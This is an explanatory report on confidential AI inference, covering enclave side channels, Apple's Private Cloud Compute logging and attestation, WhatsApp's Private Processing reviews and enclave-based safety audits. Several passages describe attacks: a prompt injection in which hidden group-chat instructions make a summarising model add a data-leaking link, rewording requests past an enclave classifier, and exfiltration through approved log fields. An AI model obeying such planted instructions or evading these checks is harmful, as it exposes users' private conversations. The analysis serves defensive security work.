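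The classifier's success rate can be misleading by itself. If 60% of visits go to one website, an attacker can name that site every time and be right 60% of the time without spying at all. Zhang and colleagues therefore measure the attacker's *advantage*, which is the improvement over the best guess without spying. In the simplest case, the secret is one of two equally likely values, and the advantage on a scale from 0 to 1 is

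(probability of a correct guess − 0.5) / 0.5

with any negative result counted as 0. A classifier that is right 90% of the time therefore scores 0.8.

One TDXRay test targeted a private lookup service, which is meant to hide which database entry a user requests. As a defence, the service read every entry on every request. A simple classifier scored only 0.02 against this defence, but a neural network that followed the sequence of changes in the encrypted memory scored 0.80.

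The network succeeded because the host on these AMD machines can read the encrypted form of the guest's memory. The same data at the same address always has the same encrypted form, so the host can tell when a stored value changes. Intel TDX does not let the host read the encrypted form, and AMD plans to hide it on its Zen 5 processors. The two scores also show that a low result from *SNPeek* is weak evidence of safety, since a better classifier may still find a leak.

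Another test involved software that Google uses to find common new words typed on its phone keyboard without revealing any one person's words. Its memory activity looked visibly different when one person submitted a different item from everyone else. In a smaller example program that does the same job, a classifier could tell the two cases apart perfectly. Adding a random number of dummy items hid the difference in one stage of that program, but an earlier stage still leaked. Zhang and colleagues did not test a language model, though the same procedure could presumably compare a tokenizer before and after a repair.

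### What shared GPUs leak

Customers who share GPU hardware can also learn about one another's work. Three recent studies demonstrate this on systems not running in confidential mode, so they don't show whether confidential mode would prevent it.

In *PAGE404* (October 2026), Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh studied NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a CPU and a GPU in one module. They divided the GPU between two containers, or isolated software environments, that shared one NVIDIA driver. A spy in one container timed the transfer of its own data into GPU memory, which varied with the activity of the customer in the other. From these timings, the spy identified which of 25 GPU programs the customer was running, with nearly 94% accuracy, and which of 20 language models, with about the same accuracy. Accuracy fell to 72% when the researchers trained the language model classifier at one cloud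 provider and tested it at another.

The spy also estimated how many tokens a model had processed, with an average error of 4.6 tokens. The test used only 20 prompts and one small model that handled a single request at a time. NVIDIA told the researchers that it does not consider the leak a security issue because the information is coarse.

Giving each customer a separate GPU does not always prevent spying. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, November 2026) describes an attack on RTX workstation and server GPUs. A spy on one GPU timed its own reads from the server's main memory. These reads slowed down when a language model on another GPU was writing to that memory. The correlation between the length of the slowdown and the length of the model's answers was 0.99 in controlled tests and 0.71 to 0.80 when the model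 decided for itself when to stop.

The spy could sometimes tell that the model had refused a request, because refusals tend to be short. This worked well on one small Qwen model and not at all on Mistral-7B, which answered the forbidden questions at full length. The leak also depended on steady writes to main memory, and a production-style server that wrote in bursts leaked nothing. Data sent through a bounce buffer produced no signal either. Confidential mode also uses bounce buffers, so it may be less exposed, but Song and colleagues did not test it.

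*NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, 2025), the oldest of the three studies, concerns traffic counters on the links between GPUs. The researchers used P100 and V100 GPUs, which predate confidential mode. When spy and victim shared a system, they could tell 18 applications apart with about 98% accuracy. On Google's cloud, they could also tell which 3D character a customer in a separate virtual machine was rendering.

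### When memory and timing records become content

The TDX results show that the sequence of entries in a memory trace can be enough to rebuild a prompt and the card number in it, even though no single entry contains any text. A monitoring policy that forbids the host from reading prompts but lets it keep technical records of memory and timing might therefore still expose them. An operator, auditor or regulator who stores such a trace should protect it as carefully as the prompt itself.

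*Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks* (2026) points out that ordinary host tools can count a guest's page faults without interfering with the guest, and that the count tends to rise as the guest claims more memory. An hourly total would help an operator plan capacity and would reveal very little about anyone's words. Recording the address and order of each fault reveals far more, and adding cache activity brings the record close to a transcript.

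Removing the addresses helps, but precise timing can still show the length of an answer and occasionally whether the model refused. Rules for monitoring therefore need to limit how often the host takes readings, which kinds it collects, and whether it records addresses. A dishonest host can ignore these rules and collect the trace anyway, so the software inside the guest has to make its memory use uninformative.

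## Apple's Private Cloud Compute: logs approved in advance

Apple Intelligence is the set of AI features on iPhones, iPads and Macs. When a request, such as summarising an email, needs a larger model than the device can run, Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles it. Apple's staff cannot log in to the PCC servers, and they see only the readings that Apple approved before it released the software.

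Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the 2024 post that introduced the design, uses an outage at an ordinary cloud company to illustrate the problem. An administrator uses emergency access to a live server, often through a remote shell, a program for typing commands on a distant machine. The company can control who gets this access but can hardly limit what they see once connected. Someone backing up a failing server might accidentally copy users' data, and a criminal who steals the administrator's password can copy it too. A routine update can also add a line of code that logs prompts, and outsiders would have no way to notice.

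### Servers without a login

Apple left remote shells and debugging tools out of PCC's servers (nodes). Nobody can add them to a running node, because the chip runs only code that Apple has signed for that node. A 2026 audit report by the accounting firm EY includes Apple's description of a further restriction called Restricted Execution Mode. A node enters this mode before it handles any user data, and from then on it runs only programs from a fixed list and blocks administrative commands.

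The node also deletes a request's data after sending the answer. It picks new random encryption keys for its storage at every restart, so nobody can read data it wrote before the restart.

Systems outside the node have access to even less information. A relay run by another company receives the device's internet address but cannot decrypt the request. Apple's load balancer can read which model the request needs, but not the address or the text. Each request carries a token that proves the device may use PCC without identifying its owner. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues found in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026) that these tokens also enforce a cap of roughly 1,000 requests a day, so Apple can limit heavy use without reading prompts.

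### One event, from code to dashboard

Apple still has to know when a node fails. It allows only "pre-specified, structured, and audited logs and metrics" to leave. Suppose a node runs out of memory while summarising an email. Going by Apple's descriptions, a report of the fault takes roughly this path:

1. **Definition.** Long before the fault, an engineer writes the event into the node's software, with a fixed name and fixed fields, such as an error code and a duration.
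2. **Review.** Apple's reviewers check whether those fields could expose user data. Apple mentions several independent layers of review but does not name the reviewers or publish their criteria.
3. **Publication.** The code that produces the event ships as part of a release. Apple enters the release's fingerprints in a public log and later publishes the software itself.
4. **Filtering.** When the fault occurs, the node creates the record and a filter checks it. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, an October 2024 post, identifies a program called splunkloggingd as the filter for logs. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), a security company's study of PCC, describes "sealed audit tables" that let only approved fields through.
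5. **Sending.** The approved fields leave the node and reach the engineers who keep the service running.

Many companies instead log freely and then search the text for private data to remove, such as card numbers. That method fails when the data appears in an unexpected form. With a list of approved fields, unexpected data stays on the node. If an engineer added a log message that quoted the email, the filter should discard it because no reviewer had approved that field.

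### What one log entry could reveal

In an invented example, a server tries to summarise an email from a clinic and fails after 1,347 milliseconds. An ordinary server might log: "Could not summarise 'Your biopsy result' from St Anne's Clinic, 2,113 tokens, 1,347 ms." A server that logs only fixed fields might send error code 17, meaning "out of memory", and a duration rounded to the nearest half second.

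| What leaves the node | What an engineer learns | What it could reveal about the request |
|---|---|---|
| Free-text message | Which email failed, and how | The clinic, the biopsy and the email's exact length |
| Error code 17 | The type of fault | Almost nothing if the fault is common |
| Duration of 1.5 seconds | Whether the node is slow | A rough idea of how much work it did |

A model produces its answer one token at a time, so an exact duration could reveal the answer's length. If each token takes 20 milliseconds, the length could be estimated almost to the token, while a half-second rounding step covers 25 tokens. Rounding loses some detail, but engineers can still detect a small slowdown across a million requests because it moves a noticeable share of them into the next step.

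Log fields limited to fixed values can still leak private information. A code for "language not supported" might apply to only a few people in a region, and a precise timestamp would help someone match the record to a particular device's network traffic. A code that appears only when a safety filter blocks an answer reveals something about the topic. Reviewers therefore have to consider whether a field contains text, how rare each value is, and what else an observer might know.

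A malicious program could also misuse approved fields on purpose. With 32 error codes and 60 possible durations, one record can take 1,920 different values, or about 11 bits of information. A 200-character prompt takes up 1,600 bits, so the program could send it in about 150 false error reports, each of which the filter would pass. A sudden run of errors might raise suspicion, but the filter cannot tell a true error code from a false one. Only someone who examines the program that fills in the fields can do that.

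### How a phone refuses an unlisted node

Apple's transparency log lists the fingerprints of all the code in every PCC release. Apple can add entries, but it cannot remove one without detection.

When a phone has a request for PCC, the load balancer offers it a small set of nodes. Each node supplies an attestation and keeps its decryption key in its Secure Enclave, a separate security processor on Apple's chips. The phone checks that Apple has certified each node and that the fingerprints of the node's software appear in the log. It then encrypts the request so that only the nodes that passed can decrypt it. A node running unlisted software can't read the request, even if Apple wrote that software.

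This makes it hard for Apple, or a government pressuring Apple, to prepare a special version of the software that records one person's prompts, because that version would have to appear in the public log. The load balancer also can't identify who sent a request, so it can't easily route that person's requests to a node running that version.

The log provides slower protection against a bad release that Apple lists openly. Apple promises to publish the software within 90 days of the log entry, or sooner if a relevant update comes out first, so a release could handle prompts for almost three months before any outsider had a copy to examine. Apple would be leaving evidence against itself, which is a strong deterrent, but outsiders might discover the problem too late to protect people whose prompts the release had already processed.

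### What outside researchers can inspect

Researchers can run a release on their own Mac in Apple's Virtual Research Environment, which imitates a node with only small changes. They can check that the log is consistent, download the software, send prompts to a demonstration model, and modify or debug the system. Apple also publishes the source code of some components, including splunkloggingd and the program on the phone that checks attestations. Apple offers up to $50,000 for reports of accidental data disclosure caused by a configuration fault and up to $1 million for reports of the worst remote attacks.

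Sentry reported in July 2026 that its researcher had used this environment to find a flaw that let an attacker redirect a node's telemetry to an outside server. Apple paid $150,000 for the finding, according to Sentry. Apple's entry in the public vulnerability register, MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), identifies the release that fixed the flaw. The case supports Apple's decision to let outsiders examine the system, but the flaw was in properly listed software, so phones would have accepted a node that had it.

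The published source code is not enough to show what a node does. Dittmar and colleagues point out that Apple publishes only part of its source code, and that researchers cannot rebuild the released programs from source to check that they match. The released programs also lack symbols, the names that help a reader follow compiled code. A researcher who finds no fault in the source of splunkloggingd must still reverse-engineer the compiled version to confirm that it behaves the same way.

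PCC's published code checks the signature on the long-lived token that a device uses to obtain its single-use tokens. When Dittmar and colleagues blanked out that signature, PCC still processed the request, so the check was evidently switched off. They could also use a single-use token between two and five times. Neither fault exposed anyone's prompts, and other tests supported Apple's privacy claims, since the model's answers did not depend on earlier requests. But anyone relying on the source code would have wrongly concluded that PCC enforced the signature check, and the same mistake could happen with a log filter.

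Inspectors also need to know which settings affect logging, because a setting can change a program's behaviour without changing its code. Apple's PCC security guide covers properties that Apple can change while a node is running, and has an appendix on the programs that use them, according to the guide's 2026 contents page as recorded by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' published documents.

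### The move to Google Cloud

Until 2026, PCC ran only on Apple's own chips. In June of that year, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that new, more demanding features would run on NVIDIA GPUs in Google's data centers. The models for these features draw on the technology behind Google's Gemini. Writing for Google, Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) confirm in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Apple and Google built the serving platform together.

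| | PCC on Apple chips | PCC on Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the hardware | Apple, partly in rented data center space | Google |
| Main chips | Apple's own | Intel CPUs with TDX, NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs, Google's Titan security chip |
| Basis of attestation | Apple's Secure Enclave | At least two independent vendors, for parts that could leak user data |
| Who approves the software | Apple | Apple |
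| Logs and metrics | Only fields approved in advance | Same general requirements, with no details announced |

Requiring two vendors means that one company's stolen signing key should not be enough to fake a trustworthy node. Apple also keeps an append-only record of every Google machine in the fleet, which makes it harder to add an altered machine unnoticed.

More unusually, Apple counts the host's operating system as part of the trusted system instead of leaving it outside the trust boundary, and applies the same rules on publication and staff access to it. In the TDXRay attack, the host recovered prompts by watching the guest's memory activity. An administrator at Google who installed a program to do this would have to change the host's software, and a phone should then refuse to use the node. This protection depends on attestation covering the host as fully as Apple intends, and it would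 not stop a physical attack on the hardware.

Apple's announcement does not mention any change to logs and metrics. It repeats the original requirements, including the ban on privileged access, so the rule about approved fields presumably still applies inside the guest. But Google has to find failing GPUs and manage power and cooling, and NVIDIA's confidential mode leaves the operator some health readings for this purpose. Apple has not specified which of these readings Google collects, how often, or how long it keeps them. Apple promised more technical detail in a later update to the security guide, and said in June that the Google nodes would gradually reach the full set of protections over a summer preview.

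*Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google* (Christoffel, 2026) reports that Apple now shows users a message for these features. The popup does not provide verifiable evidence of where PCC processed a particular request, which a developer asked for on Apple's forum in *Private Cloud Compute trust model across multiple cloud vendors*.

### What the SOC 3 report covers

A SOC 3 report is a public summary of an auditor's opinion on a company's internal controls. EY signed the report for PCC on June 25, 2026, and concluded that Apple's controls over "provisioning" were effective from May 2025 to April 2026. Provisioning is the process of checking a new node and giving it the certificate that phones check for.

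According to the report, each node must pass five checks before it receives a certificate. These are meant to confirm, among other things, that the node is genuine Apple hardware and that nobody has tampered with it since it left the factory. Members of three separate Apple teams must take part in issuing certificates, using equipment kept offline. Further controls check for certificates issued outside this procedure.

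These controls address a weakness that the transparency log can't. If Apple certified a machine whose keys it had secretly copied, that machine could present the fingerprints of listed software while Apple read the prompts, and no suspicious release would appear in the log. Outsiders can't watch Apple issue the certificates, so an auditor's evidence is useful.

The audit leaves out a good deal:

- EY gives no opinion on the performance or integrity of Apple's AI services, or on Apple's wider cybersecurity programme.
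- It did not test physical security at the three companies that rent data center space to Apple.
- It used the standard criteria for security, processing integrity and confidentiality. The same framework has criteria for privacy and availability, which the audit did not apply.
- The report describes only Apple's chips and does not mention Google Cloud.
- It does not discuss the log filter or how Apple approves log fields.

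EY also allows only Apple, its business customers and members of its research device programme to rely on the report. An ordinary iPhone owner can read the report but has no claim against EY if it is wrong.

### Debugging and incident response

On an ordinary server, an engineer who sees a strange crash can log in, read the messages and repeat the request that caused it. An engineer working on Private Cloud Compute has an error code and must reproduce the fault on a test machine with invented prompts. If the code covers two possible causes, telling them apart may require a new log field, which Apple then has to write, review and release in new software. Apple's posts give no figures for how much longer repairs take.

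Faults that depend on the wording of a prompt are probably the hardest to diagnose. When Dittmar and colleagues put thousands of exam questions to Apple's model, some sent it into an endless loop of reasoning, with a median wait of 22 seconds. The researchers could study these failures because they had chosen the questions, but Apple's staff would see only that a request had taken unusually long.

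Investigating a break-in is harder too. Investigators normally copy a server's disk and memory before anyone restarts it. A PCC node has no general tool for copying them, and a restart makes the stored data unreadable. 9to5Mac's list of the published components does include SecurityMonitorLite, which monitors events on the node such as programs starting and stopping. Apple can learn from approved signals like these that something is wrong, but it has little evidence for working out what an intruder saw.

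Companies whose employees use Apple Intelligence have even less information. They get no usage reports and no data for their own security monitoring, according to *Apple Intelligence* (Pepper, 2025), a blog post for a seller of device-management software. A bank that must show which systems handled its records could have reason to switch the service off.

### How much users still depend on Apple

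Apple writes the software, approves the log fields and signs the releases. It also designs and certifies the chips in the original nodes. A critic can fairly object that users must now trust Apple's reviewers and engineers instead of its administrators.

*The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* (Husain and Nguyen, 2026) tested a version of this objection in the case of Apple Reference Image, a feature that certifies that a photograph came from a real iPhone camera. The phone uploads the raw image and PCC turns it into a finished picture, so the program on the node must see the image unencrypted.

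Husain and Nguyen built a small model of the system on their own computers, with two versions of the image program. Both versions were in the model's transparency log, and they returned identical pictures for 27 test photographs. But one version also kept a gradient, the numbers used to adjust an AI model during training. Husain and Nguyen rebuilt the 64-by-64-pixel input almost perfectly from about 48 kilobytes of these numbers. The phone's checks accepted both versions because each was genuine, approved software.

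The experiment does not show that Apple does this, and its model omitted many of a real node's restrictions. A node that erases its storage at every restart would have to send the gradient out, which would take roughly 36,000 of the 11-bit log records in the earlier example for one small image. Fixed fields therefore offer some protection even against approved software that misbehaves, because they make large leaks slow and easy to notice.

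Data can also leave PCC through channels other than logs. Apple's privacy notice for the photo feature, which Husain and Nguyen quote, allows PCC to send sensor identifiers and some photo metadata to Apple. The security guide's 2026 contents page also lists an agent that uses tools and keeps "bounded cross-request state" during a conversation. Each such feature gives inspectors another channel to examine and makes it harder to check the 2024 promise to keep nothing after the response.

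Husain and Nguyen want Apple to publish explicit rules against learning from user data, disclose everything a node retains, and let independent parties verify what the software does. Outsiders can already do some of this verification by studying the released programs. On Google Cloud, they will also have to consider firmware and attestation systems from Intel, NVIDIA and Google. The extra vendors make it harder for any one company to cheat alone, but also give attackers more places to look for mistakes.

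## WhatsApp's Private Processing: outside review and abuse detection

WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so its owner, Meta, cannot read them. But an AI feature such as summarising a long group chat needs a model that can read the messages, and a phone often can't run one large enough. In April 2025, Meta (2025) announced Private Processing, which runs the model on Meta's servers inside confidential virtual machines. As at Apple, staff have no way to log in to these machines, and the service should keep nothing once it has answered. Apple started with its own chips, while Meta uses AMD processors with SEV-SNP and NVIDIA H100 GPUs in confidential mode.

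### The path of a request

Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper that the company last revised in October 2026, describes the route roughly as follows:

1. The phone shows Meta that it is running a genuine WhatsApp app and receives an anonymous credential, an access token similar to Apple's.
2. The phone fetches encryption keys from Fastly, an internet infrastructure company. If Meta handed out the keys itself, it could give one person a unique key and recognise their requests by it.
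3. The phone contacts Meta through a relay that Fastly runs. Like Apple's relay, it hides the phone's internet address, so Meta's gateway sees the token but not the address.
4. A load balancer picks a confidential virtual machine without knowing who the user is. That machine returns an attestation containing the phone's nonce.
5. The phone checks the attestation, and checks that another company, Cloudflare, has signed a record of the software. It then sends the messages, encrypted so that only the chosen machine can read them.
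6. A program called the orchestrator passes the messages to one or more models in other confidential virtual machines, after checking their attestations too, and returns the answer.

For some features, the phone connects directly to the chosen machine after step 5, which can reveal the phone's IP address to Meta. Meta relies on random selection and strict retry limits to avoid steering a particular person to a particular machine.

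The orchestrator has no database, and the model server discards its intermediate results after each request. The phone therefore has to resend the whole conversation history with every message.

Cloudflare's log gives weaker protection than Apple's transparency log. Cloudflare maintains it as a simple list, without the linked structure that would let outsiders detect a deleted entry, so users have to trust Cloudflare to keep it honestly. Meta releases the programs to eligible researchers but keeps the models and their system prompts (standing instructions) private, publishing only their fingerprints.

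### What leaves the confidential virtual machine

Apple sends out only fixed fields that it has approved in advance. Meta allows a wider range of output.

| Channel | What Meta receives | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Text logs | Free-text lines from programs | A filter in the guest that passes only approved messages |
| Structured logs | Request number, operation, type of error, edited error trace | Each application removes sensitive parts itself |
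| Remote diagnostics | Results of a small set of commands, and crash reports | Rate limits on some commands, and edited crash reports |
| Service counters | Numbers, such as counts of requests or errors | Review by the team that owns the service, with no filter in the guest |
| Machine readings | Use of processor, memory and disk, plus GPU utilization, memory, temperature and power | Totals for the whole machine, at intervals Meta considers safe |

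Crash reports can contain user data. Each report lists the functions the program was running, and a memory error can overwrite an entry in that list with part of a message. Meta's tool therefore drops any entry it cannot match to known code.

Service counters can reveal something about a request, although Meta treats them as safe because they contain only numbers. For example, if a counter rose by one whenever a safety check blocked an answer, anyone who read it just before and just after a single request would learn the result of that check. On a busy machine with infrequent readings, the count would combine many people's requests. The white paper doesn't list the counters or give the interval between readings.

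The text filter also deliberately doesn't apply to logs sent during startup, before the machine has created the keys for its first connections. These unfiltered logs help engineers diagnose failed starts. No user data has arrived at this stage, and the machine can't return to it later.

### NCC Group's review

Meta hired two security companies to examine the service. One was NCC Group, whose review took 115 person-days in the first half of 2025 (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025, *Security and Privacy Assessment*). The reviewers mostly read source code, but also ran some tests on development systems. They covered the relay protocol, attestation, virtual machine configuration, the models and prompts, and logging and metrics. They did not examine the systems of Fastly, Cloudflare, AMD or NVIDIA, or the outside software that Meta's code depends on.

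The review produced 21 findings: three of medium risk, fourteen of low risk and four that were informational. Meta fixed sixteen, including all three medium ones:

- Phones fetched the relay's encryption keys from Meta, which could have used them to single people out. Fastly now distributes the keys.
- Phones accepted a signed software record of any age, so an attacker could have kept running an old version with known flaws. Phones began to reject records older than 90 days, and Meta has since shortened the limit for the base system to a matter of weeks.
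- The host could attach a network card to the confidential virtual machine, which switched it on automatically and so gained an unplanned way to send data out. Meta blocked the creation of these cards.

Two findings concerned the log filter. Developers could mark a log line as safe by including an approved tag, and the filter looked for that tag anywhere in the line. Bakos Lang and colleagues pointed out that if the tag were "ALLOWED_TAG", a line marked "DEFINITELY_NOT_ALLOWED_TAG" would also pass. Meta's existing tags had square brackets that prevented this, but the code did not require them. Meta's design also required the filter to reject lines with characters outside the basic English set, but the filter did not do so. Meta corrected both faults in April 2025.

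A correct tag shows only that a developer considered the line safe. If the program inserts part of a plain-English message into a tagged line, the filter would not stop it. Meta's internal guidance at the time nevertheless recommended tags over lists of exact permitted patterns, because the patterns could become outdated as the code changed. The 2026 white paper describes lists of permitted patterns, which are stricter if developers write them narrowly.

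A third way to get private messages into logs was to send a request to the wrong enclave. Phones checked that they had reached genuine, recorded software, but not that it was the right program. If Meta had later run another enclave service that handled only public data and logged every request, an attacker who controlled the network could have diverted private messages to it, and the service would have logged them as designed. Phones now check which service a software record belongs to.

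The review's scope included metrics, and its objectives included the removal of user data from crash dumps. None of the 21 findings concerns either topic. This is mildly reassuring, though the code was still changing and Meta has revised its white paper twice since.

### What stayed open

Meta accepted the risk in four findings. Three would mainly help an attacker who had already broken into the confidential virtual machine. One of these left a short-lived private key readable there. Meta limited the damage by isolating the main application in a container.

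The fourth was message length. Encryption hides the words but leaves the size of each request and answer visible, often to the byte. Bakos Lang and colleagues recommended padding messages to a few standard sizes, which increases data by about 12% on average. Meta judged the leak too small to justify the work.

The one finding that NCC Group marked "not fixed" was that AMD's attestation proves a chip is a genuine AMD processor, but not that Meta owns it. An attacker who extracted the signing key from any such chip could impersonate one of Meta's servers, although they would also need to compromise part of Meta's network to receive the requests. Meta later began publishing the identities of its authorised machines in an external log.

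The second company, Trail of Bits, carried out a parallel review. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 findings, of which Meta resolved 16 fully and four partly. Trail of Bits rated eight findings as high severity, and Meta resolved all eight at least partly. Another concern was that converting text to tokens might leak user data through the processor's cache, the kind of leak that TDXRay later used to recover prompts on Intel machines. Trail of Bits did not review log filtering, so the only outside evidence on Meta's filter comes from NCC Group.

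### Detecting abuse without reading requests

An ordinary AI provider can scan prompts and answers for abuse, look for patterns across an account, and have staff read suspicious cases. For Private Processing, Meta kept a form of automatic scanning, which runs inside the enclave, but gave up the other two. Losing those two matters more for open-ended conversation than for summaries, and WhatsApp's Incognito Chat uses the same system for conversations with AI, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site.

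The main alternatives catch different things.

| Method | What it catches | What it misses | What the provider learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier in the enclave that blocks answers | Harmful requests or answers it recognises | Reworded requests, and patterns over time | Nothing, if the result stays inside |
| Classifier in the enclave that sends out a flag | The same, plus repeated attempts if flags can be linked | Reworded requests | That someone probably raised a forbidden topic |
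| Rate limits on credentials | Floods of requests and automated probing | A single harmful request | Roughly how heavily an account uses the service |
| Metadata | Sudden surges and signs of tampering | What anyone asked | Timing and size of messages |
| User reports | Harm that a user notices and wants to report | Harm that the user wanted | Whatever the user chooses to send |

Meta uses the first method. In the version NCC Group reviewed, a second language model, the Output Guard, checked each summary against Meta's standards before the phone received it. The 2026 white paper lists further files for "integrity" checks (Meta's usual term for enforcing its content rules), including thresholds and a database. Meta says it designed the service so that it cannot observe the classifiers' results, even from the size of the traffic between the classifiers and the orchestrator.

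That protects users, but Meta can't tell when the same person tries repeatedly to get around the classifier. The service also doesn't retain each attempt, so someone can keep rewording a request until it passes. The traffic protection Meta describes applies between its own machines, so if a blocked request produces a short standard reply, the length of the encrypted reply to the phone might still reveal the refusal unless Meta pads it.

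Outsiders have little way to check what such a classifier looks for. The Output Guard is a private Meta model, and its fingerprint shows when it has changed but not how. A government could pressure Meta to add a political topic to the list, and researchers examining the published programs might see only a new fingerprint. Bakos Lang and colleagues suggest depositing the private files with a third party, who could later prove what the service had been running.

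#### Why a flag alone is hard to use

Releasing a flag would let a provider act on repeated abuse, but false alarms are a serious problem when nobody can read the requests. Suppose a service handles 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are seriously abusive, and its classifier catches 90 of those but wrongly flags one in every thousand harmless requests. The classifier would produce about 10,090 flags a day, and fewer than 1% would be correct. An ordinary provider's staff could read the flagged requests and dismiss the mistakes, but an enclave provider would have only the flags.

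A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more abuse. The provider could also wait for several flags from one account, but it would need to link the flags to that account, and Private Processing uses anonymous credentials to prevent that linking. Even a single flag reveals something sensitive if its category is narrow, such as self-harm.

#### Limits without identities

The credentials give Meta some control over abuse, because its credential server can identify the account requesting a token and limit how many it issues. The phone mathematically disguises each token before the server signs it, then removes the disguise without invalidating the signature. When the token comes back with a request, Meta can confirm its own signature but can't match the token to the account that received it.

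Such a limit slows attempts to flood the service or try thousands of rewordings, but asking one harmful question requires only one use of a credential. Meta's white paper gives no figure for the limit. Meta could also refuse credentials to an abusive account, but the grounds for doing so would have to come from outside Private Processing.

Hess and colleagues found that Meta could have identified users despite the anonymity protections by changing the signing keys or issuing invalid tokens. Meta fixed both problems, and phones now also get the credential keys through Fastly.

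#### Metadata and user reports

Meta uses metadata mainly to protect its machines. It monitors the host for new programs, unexpected hardware, network connections and remote logins, any of which might indicate an attempt to tamper with an enclave. This can catch a dishonest employee without collecting more data from the guest. It does not help find a user who asks for instructions to commit a crime, because that request looks like any other from outside the enclave.

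User reports can supply the missing content with the user's consent. They would help when the model gives someone dangerous medical advice, but a person who asked for help with fraud is unlikely to report a useful answer. Meta's white paper doesn't describe a channel for reporting abuse in Private Processing.

It does describe transparency reports, which users can switch on and export from their phones. These contain the messages sent, the response, and the attestation of the machines involved, and Meta intends them for checking the service's privacy. A user could presumably attach one to a complaint, but the listed signatures cover the software and hardware, not the wording of the response, so they would not show whether the user had edited the text.

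#### Preventing misuse by design

A provider can sometimes remove the means of abuse instead of detecting the abuse. NCC Group considered an attack in which someone joins a WhatsApp group late, can't see the earlier messages, and posts a message with hidden instructions for the AI. When another member asks for a summary, the model follows the instructions and adds a link whose address contains details from the earlier conversation. Clicking the link sends those details to the attacker. Meta stopped WhatsApp from turning text in summaries into clickable links, which blocks this route without anyone inspecting messages.

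### Services that also protect the model

The 2025 design paper by Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic recommends different logging practices to protect users' data and model weights. It recommends that customers be able to confirm that the enclave doesn't save or log their text in a form anyone could read later. It also recommends logging every use of the key that decrypts the weights, so that the owner can trace illicit use. For especially risky models, the owner could keep the key server offline except when an enclave needs to load the weights.

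These key logs are useful for security and contain nothing about users' conversations. Weights are also easier to protect because they are so large that limiting a server's outgoing data slows their theft. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. At a limit of one megabyte per second, leaking the whole model would take more than 11 days. The same limit would have no effect on misuse by a customer, since a harmful prompt might be only a few hundred bytes.

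The paper does not cover misuse by users. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, a post that accompanied it, describes a possible future feature in which the enclave would refuse to run the model unless a safety classifier had signed the request. An intruder who reached the model server directly could not then skip the classifier. The signature check would block unsigned requests rather than report them, and it need not reveal to anyone what a request contained.

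In the system the post sketches, a separate server decrypts each prompt, converts it to tokens, and encrypts the tokens before passing them on. Anthropic could presumably scan for abuse there, as an ordinary provider does. That makes misuse easier to handle than at WhatsApp, but users' privacy then depends on the security of that server, which the post treats as out of scope.

Cohere sells its encrypted service to organisations and gives each one dedicated machines. Its security page doesn't cover misuse or set out a logging policy. The page lists the timing and size of requests and the choice of model as information that may remain visible. Because each customer has its own machines, Cohere could link this metadata to a particular organisation, though not necessarily to an employee. The customer can monitor its own staff before their prompts are encrypted, so Cohere has less need to monitor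 them. This doesn't help if the organisation itself is misusing the model.

### Checking a promise to keep nothing

Customers can't see whether a company keeps its promise not to retain prompts. On an ordinary service, they have only the contract and perhaps an auditor's opinion. With Private Processing, they also have the two outside reviews, which looked for retained messages and found none, and attestation, which ties each connection to software that Meta has recorded with Cloudflare.

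The chain still has gaps. The reviews examined code from 2025, and Meta updates the base system every week. Researchers can inspect the newer programs, but when Hess and colleagues wrote, researchers could not rebuild the machine images from public source code to confirm that the two matched. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that when one party builds the enclave alone, the others can't be sure that it hasn't added a way to extract their data. Both of Meta's reviewers recommended an open-source, reproducible build process, which Cohere says it has.

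Bakos Lang and colleagues also question how independent the outside companies are. Fastly and Cloudflare have contracts with Meta, not with WhatsApp's users, so the main deterrent against colluding with Meta is the damage to their reputations if someone found out.

Web search creates a separate retention problem. When a question needs current information, a model inside the enclave generates a search query and sends it in plain text to Meta's ordinary servers, which forward it to a search company. Meta limits each query to 100 characters and each prompt to five queries, and does not attach the user's identity. Users can see the queries and switch the feature off. But 100 characters is enough for a name and a diagnosis, and the white paper doesn't specify how long Meta or the search company keeps the queries.

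## Attestable Audits: running the check inside the enclave

WhatsApp's abuse classifier runs inside an enclave for one company, but an enclave can also run a check for two parties who distrust each other. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for safety tests of AI models. The developer supplies the model, the auditor supplies the test questions and the code that marks the answers, and the enclave releases only a signed score.

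The auditor needs secrecy as much as the developer does. If an auditor sends its test questions through the developer's ordinary service, the developer can see them and could train on them, deliberately or by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in the training of about half of 31 models.

*TRUCE* (2024) had already proposed testing private models on private questions inside an enclave. *Attestable Audits* also addresses how a customer can check, after the test, whether the model answering them is the one that passed.

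### The three steps

Each step runs in a fresh enclave that starts from a public software image. Anyone sending in a model, a test or a prompt first checks the enclave's attestation.

| Step | What the enclave measures | What the hardware signs | What the enclave publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare (optional) | The full model and a compressed copy | Both fingerprints together | The signed pair |
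| Audit | The model, and the test code with its data | The fingerprints of model and test, and supposedly the score | The score and the signed record |
| Inference | The model, for comparison with the audit record | The model's fingerprint, the prompt, the answer and the score | Its startup attestation; the signed answer goes only to the user |

The **Prepare** stage is needed because a large model may not fit in the audit enclave. The enclave compresses the model by storing each weight in fewer bits, and the signed pair proves that the small model came from the large one. The pair doesn't prove that the two models behave alike, so a developer could submit a model that looks safer once compressed. The developer also chooses which model to submit, and this stage doesn't verify that it is the one customers use.

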